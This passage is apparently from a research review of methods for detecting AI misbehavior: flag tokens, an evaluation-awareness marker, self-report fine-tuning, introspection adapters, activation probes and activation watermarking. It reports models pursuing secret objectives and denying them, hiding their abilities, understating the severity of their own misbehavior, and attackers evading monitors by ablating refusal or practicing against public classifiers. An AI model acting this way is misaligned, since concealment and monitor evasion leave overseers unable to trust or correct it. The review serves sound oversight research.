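The first term is large when the model gives the flag a low probability in a harmful answer. The researchers pick a random position in the answer, usually an early one, and train the model to predict the flag at each position up to that point. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written, and the third does the same for harmless conversations. The model should therefore learn to produce the flag in harmful answers while otherwise behaving much as it did before.

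In the tests, the researchers counted the flag as raised if its probability passed a threshold (1% for Mistral and 0.1% for the other two models), even if the model did not write it. The company running the model would check this probability and remove any flag before the user saw the reply.

The flag held up well against attacks an ordinary user might manage. In one, the attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model. In another, the attacker asked the same question up to 16 times. Almost every attempt ended in a refusal or a flag. A stronger attack edited the model's activations to disable its ability to refuse. The flag still appeared on Llama, but the attack defeated it on Mistral and Phi. An attacker with that much access could use the harmful answer even if it was flagged, so Xhonneux and colleagues do not claim to protect models whose weights are public.

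They did test a defense against attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service to make a model harmful. They stored the flag training as a LoRA add-on and applied it again after an attacker had fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples. This restored much of the detection, although catching more harmful answers still meant more false alarms. A variant that always put the flag at the start of the answer had done about as well against most other attacks, but it did much worse against this one.

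Xhonneux and colleagues used 159 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. Even zero false alarms on that many prompts would show only, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate was below about 2%. The test is also limited because the harm in these answers is visible in the text, so another model could recognize it by reading them. A normal-looking booking would not reveal a secret instruction to favor one airline. To flag that instruction, a model would have to respond to what it knows about its own aims.

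### A marker for recognizing tests

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes that someone is testing it. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give some property so that they can study it. This one visibly labels a kind of recognition that newer models mention less often in their written reasoning. The experiment measured how well training can tie a marker to a condition that the model has to judge for itself. It cannot show whether a model would mark its own wrongdoing, because recognizing a test is not misbehavior.

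The first of two training stages used 164,470 documents written by GPT-4.1, such as blog posts and academic papers. They are set in a fictional world where a company named Guild AI makes the X100 series of models, which add the section sign whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. After fine-tuning on these documents, Qwen used the marker but also deliberated about it openly. On a sample of tests, the section sign appeared in 56% of its written reasoning.

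The second stage removed this deliberation. The researchers collected the model's responses to ten sets of test questions and to real conversations from the WildChat collection. They kept test responses that contained the marker and conversation responses that did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, then edited the reasoning to remove any mention of tests or markers. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate 5,000 of the edited responses, then trained it on 31,644 pairs of responses, using a method that makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. In half the pairs, the worse response was the unedited original. In the other half, the marker was also missing from a test answer or present in an ordinary one.

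Donnelly and colleagues tested the finished model under five conditions. The first added nothing to the system prompt, and the second added a statement that the model belonged to the X100 series. The other three included that statement and added another, which was that the model was undergoing a capability evaluation, that it was in use by an enterprise customer, or that it was not in an evaluation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the marker appeared.

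| Test | No added prompt | X100 | X100, in evaluation | X100, in customer use | X100, not in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agentic Misalignment (workplace simulations) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
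| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Under the X100 prompt alone, the marker appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, although both are standard tests. Its appearance depended mainly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. When the original Qwen's reasoning noted that a question looked like a test item, the trained model marked its answer 72% of the time, compared with 17% for other questions. When the original suspected that the user was trying to test it, the rate was only 11%, compared with 24% for other questions. In one set of reasoning puzzles, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", was almost enough to predict whether the marker would appear.

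The way the researchers selected training data may have contributed to this. The ten sets of test questions included harmful requests, but the researchers kept a test response only if the model had already marked it. The training therefore reinforced the cues the model was already using and contained no corrected examples of tests the model had missed.

A missing marker can mean that the model did not recognize the test, or that it did and left the marker out. The prompt announcing an evaluation helps to separate these explanations because it tells the model that it is being tested. On HarmBench, this prompt raised the marker rate to 94.3%, so the model could use the marker there but had not usually treated the requests as tests. On Agentic Misalignment, where the model works inside a simulated company and may resort to blackmail, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.4%, so the model almost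 always left the marker out even when it had been told about the test.

Donnelly and colleagues attribute the failure on agentic tasks to the tasks' format, since using tools looks very different from answering the questions in the training data. Tool use cannot be the whole explanation, because in their version of Agentic Misalignment the model wrote a single reply and used no tools. The marker also appeared only 7.5% of the time when the model knew it was in an evaluation and had to judge whether another AI's answer was safe. Whatever the cause, a misbehavior marker with the same gaps would work in question-and-answer tests but fail in an agent with access to a company's email, where misbehavior can do far more damage.

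The marker was also easy to switch off, since telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to below 1% on every test. This is reasonable for a marker that follows the model's beliefs, because the prompt changes those beliefs, but it lets whoever writes the system prompt largely suppress the marker. A marker for misbehavior could fail the same way if a prompt convinced the model that a harmful action was authorized. The model could also describe the marker's purpose when asked, so a model with a reason to avoid detection would know to leave the marker out.

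The training lowered the model's score on MMLU from 91.5% to 88.4% and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 85.9% to 81.6%. The model's responses also became much shorter, probably because the edited examples contained less reasoning. A developer might avoid some of these effects by leaving the reasoning alone, since a misbehavior marker does not require the model to stop discussing what it is doing.

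### Finding examples without teaching misbehavior

A model needs examples of misbehavior to learn to mark it. Collecting a model's own bad answers, as the blog proposal suggests, gives realistic examples but few serious ones, because a well-trained model rarely does anything seriously wrong where its developers can see it. Xhonneux and colleagues produced examples by disabling a model's ability to refuse and generating 32 answers to each harmful prompt. Developers can also instruct a model to misbehave, but it might then learn to mark only the misbehavior it was told to commit. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, however, agents that learned to report misbehavior they had been instructed to commit also reported misbehavior they undertook without instructions.

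Such data can make a model worse. The insecure-code experiments showed that a few thousand bad examples can make a model broadly misaligned, and descriptions of misbehavior carry a similar risk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behavior, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Adapting Donnelly and colleagues' method to misbehavior would require fictional documents that describe, many thousands of times, an AI that misbehaves and then marks it, and the model might learn to misbehave as well as to mark it.

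Keeping all harmful material out of training does not solve the problem either. When Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest part of their data, the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it.

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing which tokens the model learns to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tagged bad answer makes both the answer and the tag more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided this, since none of their three terms rewards the model for writing the harmful text. The model gets that text as context and learns only to predict the flag. The same precaution would work for the blog proposal if the developer trained the model to predict only the tag, not the answer before it.

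The tag could become a trigger. If bad behavior in the training data always comes with the tag, the model may learn to behave badly whenever the tag is present, much as Korbak and colleagues' labels determined what kind of text came next. Further training on harmless examples might hide this connection without breaking it. This happened when Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair insecure-code models, even with a different set of harmless examples. Xhonneux and colleagues' second term guards against a trigger by keeping the text after the flag close to the original model's. For any other marker, developers can test for a trigger by inserting the marker into harmless conversations and checking whether the model behaves worse.

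## Training models to admit misbehavior when questioned

Developers can also train a model to tell the truth about its conduct when asked, rather than to produce a marker unprompted as it works. This leaves the model's ordinary output alone. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 in the flight-booking experiment, using a method they call *self-report fine-tuning*.

### Learning to admit wrong answers

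The 770 training examples came from 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects. GPT-4.1 wrote each question along with a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer became one example. For instance, when a user asks what the death of cells from injury or disease is called, the assistant correctly answers "necrosis" in one example and incorrectly answers "apoptosis" in the other. In the second turn, the assistant truthfully says whether its answer was correct.

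The fine-tuning covered both turns, so it taught the model to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 has the same main results as the November 2025 version, but adds tests showing that training on the wrong answers is essential. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the second turn and supplied the first answer as context, it admitted hidden objectives much less often on two of the four tasks. On all four, questioning no longer recovered any details of the objective.

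Their explanation is that learning to answer falsely makes the model less truthful, and training on the second turn then corrects this. Training on the first turn alone lowered the accuracy of the model's admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that is already honest in the training examples learns little about honesty from them.

Another test separated honesty from accuracy. The researchers chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. They trained one copy to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted what the model apparently believed. This copy mostly failed to admit hidden objectives. A second copy, trained to call its own wrong answers true and the right answers false, showed much of the original training's effect. The habit of reporting what the model believes therefore seems to carry over to new situations,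 even when those beliefs are wrong.

Instructions in the training examples also matter, much as they do in inoculation prompting. When Li and colleagues added a system prompt in the 2025 version telling the model to admit factual errors, questioning recovered no details on two of the four tasks. A prompt describing an uncompromisingly honest assistant had the opposite effect on two tasks.

### Questioning agents about secret objectives

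The four test tasks lasted 20 to 150 turns. Besides booking expensive flights, the agent might have to email a user's location to an outside address while planning a day trip, or get an email address from a student or send the student a suspicious link while tutoring. The researchers ran each task 20 times with the secret objective and 20 times without, and asked the model each question ten times per run.

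Their main score, F1, combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of secret objectives that the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted a secret objective when asked directly, so its F1 was 0. After self-report fine-tuning, its average F1 was 0.98, although it completed its secret objectives about as often as before. That score depends on the test having equal numbers of runs with and without a secret objective. If only one run in a thousand had one, a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give an F1 of about 0.16.

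Multiple-choice questions about hidden goals worked best, and questions about honesty or compliance with the rules worked fairly well. Questions about harm worked worst, possibly because misbehavior such as booking an expensive flight is not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

To find out what the objective was, the researchers asked the model four questions. The model first chose between two statements about whether it had a secret objective, then completed the sentence "My secret objective is", and then answered two questions about further details. Each objective had three details, and a detail counted as recovered if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. The average share of details recovered ranged from 28% to 100% depending on the task, compared with 0% for ordinary GPT-4.1. Leaving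 out the multiple-choice question led to more denials, apparently because a model tends to stay consistent with an admission it has already made.

The researchers also gave the model a decoy, an innocent objective to cite if it revealed that it had a second one. This did not significantly reduce the details recovered on three of the four tasks, and the model used the decoy in only 10% to 32% of interrogations. A simpler technique did much worse on this test. The researchers wrote the opening words of a confession for Claude Sonnet 4, which had received no self-report training, and let it continue. This recovered every detail when there was no decoy. With a decoy, recovery fell by 40 to 48 percentage points on three tasks and Claude mentioned the decoy almost every time, so forcing a model to start confessing does not ensure that it tells the truth.

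All of these objectives were in the system prompt, so a developer who kept the prompt could have read them there. The experiment is useful because these objectives stand in for ones that a model acquires in training, which nobody can look up. But Li and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to trained objectives. A model may learn to pursue such an objective without being able to describe it. The admissions also describe instructions rather than actions, so an investigator would still have to check what the model did.

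### The cost of teaching a model to be wrong

Self-report fine-tuning made the model less obedient in general. When a system prompt and a user gave conflicting instructions, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. The order to keep the objective secret was also in the system prompt, so some admissions may reflect disobedience more than honesty. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause, and they recommend tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction.

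The model also became less reliable on facts. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks, but short factual questions resemble the training data more closely than those benchmarks do. In a spring 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li used short factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, while GPT-4.1 got 9% wrong when asked again.

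The researchers tried to reduce errors by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes by itself instead of wrong answers it never gives. The model trained on GPT-4.1's own mistakes had an error rate of 11%, compared with 48% for a matched model trained on the other wrong answers. But the more accurate model was much worse at admitting hidden objectives. In another test, the researchers supplied an answer and told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. The model trained on answers GPT-4.1 never gives confessed 48 percentage points more often when the supplied answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on GPT-4.1's own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, the same as for ordinary GPT-4.1.

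Chaurasia and colleagues found that training on mistakes the model made only occasionally worked as poorly as training on mistakes it made most of the time. This is evidence against a natural explanation, which is that the model believes its own mistakes, so calling them false does not teach it to report its beliefs. The test was small and used only one model, but it leaves the success of foreign mistakes without a good explanation.

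Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. A developer could keep ordinary GPT-4.1 as the agent and have a retrained copy answer questions about the agent's transcripts. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy detected objectives slightly less well and recovered noticeably fewer details, and the decoy now worked. This avoids damage to the agent but gives up the coupling, because the copy is in effect a separate monitor.

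### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, dealt with behaviors that are in a model's weights and not in its prompt. They started with one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known behavior. One copy played down fire risks, another added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another kept mentioning tidal pools. The researchers then trained a single LoRA add-on, the *introspection adapter*, to make every copy describe its own behavior when asked. The training minimizes:

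L(A) = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the change in weights that gave copy i its behavior, A is the adapter, x is a general question such as whether the model does anything unusual, and y is a correct description of that copy's behavior. Training changes A but leaves M and every Δᵢ fixed. Since the questions are much the same for all copies but the correct descriptions differ, the adapter can do well only by making the answer depend on Δᵢ. In a second stage, the researchers had a language model score the resulting descriptions and trained the adapter to make accurate ones more likely than invented ones.

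An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new copy of the same base model. The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Their makers had also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its behavior. The table shows the result along with three others.

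| Models under test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Investigator identified the behavior 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Nine models that secretly answer encrypted harmful requests | Five-guess summary included the behavior 57.8% of the time | None given |
| A model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in its reward | Described 16 of the habits | 2 without the adapter |
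| Two models that hide their abilities | 33.0% of answers mentioned deliberate underperformance | 15.8% for similar models that do not do this |

The adapter had not been trained on encrypted text, and it reported the missing refusals without mentioning the cipher. The model with 52 habits also never stated the goal behind them, which was to score well with the reward system. Ten other detection methods had failed to reliably identify the two models that hid their abilities, so even a modest difference was new.

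Adapters worked much better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, they produced correct descriptions of new behaviors, of the same general kinds as those in the training set, 37.7% of the time with a model of 0.6 billion weights and 77.3% with one of 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. More variety in the training set also helped, but much less on unfamiliar models. As the number of training categories grew from one to seven, the 14-billion-weight model's rate on familiar kinds of behavior rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then leveled off.

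The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It tends to attribute some of the behaviors used in training to models that lack them, especially the unmodified base model. The AuditBench score doesn't reflect this, because the investigator gets credit if any of ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. A lead of six percentage points on such a test makes the adapter useful for raising suspicions, but each one needs to be checked by other means.

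It is also unclear whether a model that denies a trained behavior is concealing a belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A model may simply have learned to produce a denial after a certain question. Cooney and colleagues built 13 alternative models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One gives French translations feminine endings because it takes the user to be a woman, then denies knowing the user's gender. Such models would more strictly test whether an adapter can get a model to reveal what it is hiding.

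### Answers to questions and unprompted reports

Investigators can repeat a question, reword it and follow it up. Because the model makes admissions only when questioned, false ones stay out of ordinary conversations. But someone has to ask, and by then an agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email or deleting files. An unprompted report from the model can come early enough to stop the action.

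Models that haven't been trained to disclose misbehavior are poor at admitting it when asked and at reporting it themselves. GPT-4.1 denied its secret objectives when asked, and the models that Golchin and Wetter studied in October 2026 seldom used a reporting tool. Their study covered three kinds of misbehavior, with 50 cases of each: following a hint on a math or science question, using a hint that looked like a leaked answer, and tailoring advice to a personal attribute such as age. GPT-5 read each complete session, including the model's reasoning, and judged which cases warranted a report. At first, the number of reports was about 16% of the number of warranted cases. It rose to 87% when models were required to make at least one tool call, and to 147% when their evaluation depended on a call. The last figure exceeds 100% because models also filed unwarranted reports.

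Golchin and Wetter's breakdown of severity ratings qualifies their finding that models never report severe misbehavior. Across all conditions, models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high in severity, but labeled 474 of them low. A reviewer who sorted reports by the models' labels would therefore have put nearly all of these cases at the bottom. "High" severity also has a mild meaning here, since it covers any case where the misbehavior shaped both the model's reasoning and its answer. The models named the type of misbehavior fairly accurately, so they seem to recognize what they did and understate how serious it was.

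Training can also improve unprompted reports. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, GPT-4.1 agents learned to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved, and the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with self-report fine-tuning, but together the experiments suggest that training affects reporting more than questioning does.

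The effect of that training may not last. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught a small Qwen model to acknowledge failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and ignored the acknowledgments. Across 20 runs with different random choices, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but it acknowledged anywhere from 26% to 90% of its failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, made the acknowledgment rate vary from 19% to 85%. A developer who measured the rate and then continued training would not know what rate to expect afterward.

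Habits were far more stable when they had a clear trigger. Feng and colleagues trained the model to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it, and after reinforcement learning the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90%. When a label in the prompt determined whether to say it, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs. A direct question is also a clear trigger, so admissions on request may be more stable than unprompted ones, although the question determines only when the model reports, not whether the report is true. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original responses when it failed a puzzle also made acknowledgments much more consistent, but it caused the smaller models to solve fewer puzzles.

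### Self-knowledge or a style of answering

If a model can report no more about its conduct than a reader of the transcript could, a developer could question a different model about the same transcript instead. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the philosophical term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. For example, people know whether they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Language models do not show privileged access when they report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, because their reports follow the style of the text. A model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is, and anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess.

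In the usual test, researchers train two models, A and B, on the same records of A's behavior, then have both predict what A will do. If A has privileged access to itself, it should predict better than B. Felix Binder and colleagues found this advantage in 2024 for simple hypothetical questions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models also learn to explain their own internal workings more accurately than other models can, even when those other models are more capable.

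Critics reply that models predict each other better the more alike they are, so a model would predict itself best because it is most like itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have a real advantage in predicting themselves, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but denies that this advantage shows any awareness of how they process information.

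The advantage has not appeared on more varied behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for surprising mistakes in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short function because of its parameter names, and renaming them almost eliminated the error. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior or each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training made the models better at predicting themselves, up to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Self-reports can therefore improve without privileged access.

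The results are worse for models that haven't been trained to predict their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models misbehaved or made errors in various situations and asked the models to predict these rates. The predictions had almost no correlation with actual behavior (0.04). Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28), and averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked better (0.35). The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it predicted less harmful behavior than when asked about AI agents in general.

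Models seem to find fine-tuned habits easier to describe than the behavior in these tests. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could say so, even though their training data never described the habit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed overall.

The self-report fine-tuning experiment rules out the simplest version of the view that models merely learn a style of answering, which is that they learn to confess whenever someone asks. The model almost never confessed in the harmless runs. The experiment does not settle the question, though, because the secret objective was in the prompt and the model only had to repeat it.

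Introspection adapters provide better evidence that models can access information about their own behavior, since the adapters can get models to describe behaviors that appear nowhere in the conversation. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding even a single vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, which suggests that the model already represents this information in a form close to words. But the false alarms are consistent with a learned style, because the models describe the kinds of behavior found in the training descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect in the strict sense, and an auditor does not need them to, as long as the description changes when the behavior does. This is easier to test on models whose behavior is known than on a model with an unknown objective.

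## Signatures written into the model's activations

Marker tokens and admissions are part of a model's text, so the model can leave them out and users may see them. A signature in the activations reduces both problems. A developer can search the activations for a pattern that already accompanies misbehavior, or choose a pattern and train the model to produce it when it misbehaves. Searching for an existing pattern doesn't change the model, but nothing guarantees that the pattern will keep accompanying the misbehavior, and anyone with a similar model can find it too.

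### Patterns that already exist

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested how well an existing pattern predicts whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Safety training tends to separate a model's activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, and Messenger expected that removing the training would close the gap. The test used 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction, and the gap along it is:

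separation = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests) ÷ pooled standard deviation

Messenger measured the separation of 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and a model passed if its separation was above 3.5. Seven were ordinary chat models, two had no chat or safety training, and five were versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing. Each model also received 20 harmful requests.

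Models with greater separation tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.546. Separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance (the square of the correlation). The correlation between the models' ranks on the two measures was weaker, at −0.423, and with only 14 models it could easily be due to chance. Two altered models passed the test while complying almost every time.

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests it complied with |
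|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusals removed | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% |

Messenger then compared each altered model's direction with the original model's, treating a cosine similarity below 0.8 as a sign of tampering. Messenger reports that this test catches the altered Gemma, although its similarity averaged about 0.84 across layers, which is above the cutoff. The test misses DarkIdol, whose direction had barely changed.

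The separations are also imprecise. When Messenger recalculated them on random resamples of the 16 pairs, the typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, almost as large as the passing score. When each of the 14 models in turn was classified using thresholds set on the other 13, 10 were put in the right category. In two of the four errors, though, the model's behavior supported the measurement rather than its label.

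A model can still recognize harm after it has stopped refusing, because recognition and refusal depend on different directions in its activations. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that these directions are nearly at right angles in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Even when an attack had kept the model from recognizing a request as harmful, its activations showed signs of harm once it was writing the answer. Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that harmful content activated both directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by more than three quarters. This training links two naturally occurring directions to prevent harmful answers, and an attacker with a copy of the original model could calculate both.

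### Probes on a changing model

Existing patterns also move when a developer updates the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, altered the models in up to twelve ways, and reapplied the same probes. Duan measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning with LoRA or a close variant lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases. Storing the weights at lower precision did so in at most about 3% of cases. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had usually survived in a shifted direction.

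A probe's false-positive rate can rise sharply while its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, not on the threshold for an alarm. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking is unchanged but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with another public version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst one, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of them. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

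Reinforcement learning can do more damage. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes for truthfulness fell to an average AUROC of 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that had not targeted them. The paper's own experiments show that a probe can score below chance even when the information is still present. Probes fitted only on contexts where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.

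### Training a pattern into the model

A developer can instead make the pattern part of what the model learns. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attached small linear predictors to one layer of a model during training. They had to read chosen facts about the text from the activations, and the training penalized the model as well as the predictors for errors:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × predictor loss

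The weight w sets how much readability counts. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the chosen content was which words from a set appeared in the text. New probes trained afterwards could read up to 64 such words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the readability training. With suitable settings, the model became only slightly worse at predicting text.

With 512 words, the simplest version failed. Any given word was missing from most texts, so the predictors reached a low loss by always answering "absent", and the new probes could not detect which words were present. Giving both answers equal weight fixed this. Misbehavior is also rare, so a developer applying this method to it would need a similar correction and a separately trained probe to check the result.

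Dingeto's method makes content easier to read for anyone who has the activations, while activation watermarking makes it readable to someone with a secret key. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues designed it in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) for a company that hosts a model and wants to detect harmful answers it failed to prevent. Many safety classifiers are public, so attackers can test prompts on a private copy until one gets through, and the company never sees the failed attempts. The secret key, which is also a feature of text watermarks, is meant to make tests on that copy a poor guide to what the real detector will catch.

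The key works as the seed of a random number generator, which draws a random direction w for each monitored layer. At each token t, the detector compares the layer's activation h(t) with w by cosine similarity:

c(t) = (h(t) · w) ÷ (|h(t)| × |w|)

For opposite directions the result is −1. With several monitored layers, c(t) is the sum of their similarities. Fine-tuning then minimizes one of two losses, depending on the label of the training response:

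harmful response: L = sum over t of [KL(t) − λ × r(t) × c(t)]

harmless response: L = sum over t of [KL(t) + λ × r(t) × c(t)]

KL(t) is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's. The other term pulls activations toward w on harmful responses and toward −w on harmless ones, and λ sets how strongly. In a harmful response, the sum starts where the harmful content starts. The factor r(t) rises from 0 to 1 by the last token, because harmful answers usually become more explicit as they go on.

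At detection time nobody has marked where the harm begins, so the detector averages c(t) over the whole response, giving later tokens more weight:

T = sum of s(t) × c(t) ÷ sum of s(t)

The weight s(t) grows steadily from the first token of the response to the last. The detector raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold τ. To get a 1% false-positive rate, the company scores a separate set of harmless responses and sets τ so that 1% of the scores exceed it.

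### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, each response has one token, and the key gives the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Every activation in the table below has length 5, so its similarity to w is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, divided by 5.

| Response | Activation before | Similarity before | Activation after | Similarity after |
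|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Harmless | (3, −4) | −0.28 | (0, −5) | −0.80 |

With λ = 5 and r(t) = 1, the loss on the harmful response before fine-tuning is 0 − 5 × 0 = 0, because the divergence is 0. If the new activation changes the model's predictions by a divergence of 0.3, the loss becomes 0.3 − 5 × 0.96 = −4.5. For the harmless response, assuming a divergence of 0.1 after the change, the loss falls from 5 × (−0.28) = −1.4 to 0.1 + 5 × (−0.80) = −3.9. Both changes lower the loss, so training pushes the model toward them. If the change to the harmful response had produced a divergence above 4.8, it would have raised the loss.

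With a threshold of 0.4, the harmful response raises an alarm and the harmless one does not. Another harmful response might move only as far as (4.8, −1.4). Its similarity is 0.35, so the detector misses it.

A different detector, with the key direction (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to w, gives the harmful activation (4, 3) a score of only 0.28 and raises no alarm. An attacker who tested a prompt on that detector would wrongly conclude that the prompt was safe to use. (In reality each key comes with its own fine-tuned model, so the activation would differ as well.) Two random directions in a plane are often close together, but in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, their cosine similarity is typically around 0.02.

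### Detection rates on Qwen2.5-7B

Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with three other monitors, all set to a 1% false-positive rate. Two of them, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, are public models that classify text. The third was an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers as the watermark, so it shows how well an existing pattern works without a key. The table gives the share of harmful answers that escaped detection. The first row covers four types of attack that did not use knowledge of the monitor. The second covers attackers who knew the method and could practice on their own version of the monitor, but did not have the company's key.

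| Attackers | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Activation watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use the method | 64–90% | 39–88% | 33–86% | 34–68% |
| Knew the method but not the key | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

The probe and the watermark separated harmful from harmless answers about equally well under ordinary attacks, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97 for the probe and 0.90 to 0.96 for the watermark. On one type of attack, the probe missed fewer harmful answers than the watermark (33% against 46%). The key mattered most when attackers prepared for the monitor. This preparation raised the probe's miss rate on one type of attack from 75% to 93%, because anyone who trains a similar probe finds nearly the same direction.

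Preparing for the watermark had the opposite effect. The same type of attack escaped detection 37% of the time when attackers prepared for the watermark and 68% when they did not. But attackers who know about the watermark can choose not to prepare for it, so a company should plan for the higher rate. The two experiments selected their harmful answers differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable. If attackers choose whichever approach works better, 68% of attacks escape the watermark, compared with 88% to 93% for the other monitors. The watermark still performs better, but by much less than the second row suggests.

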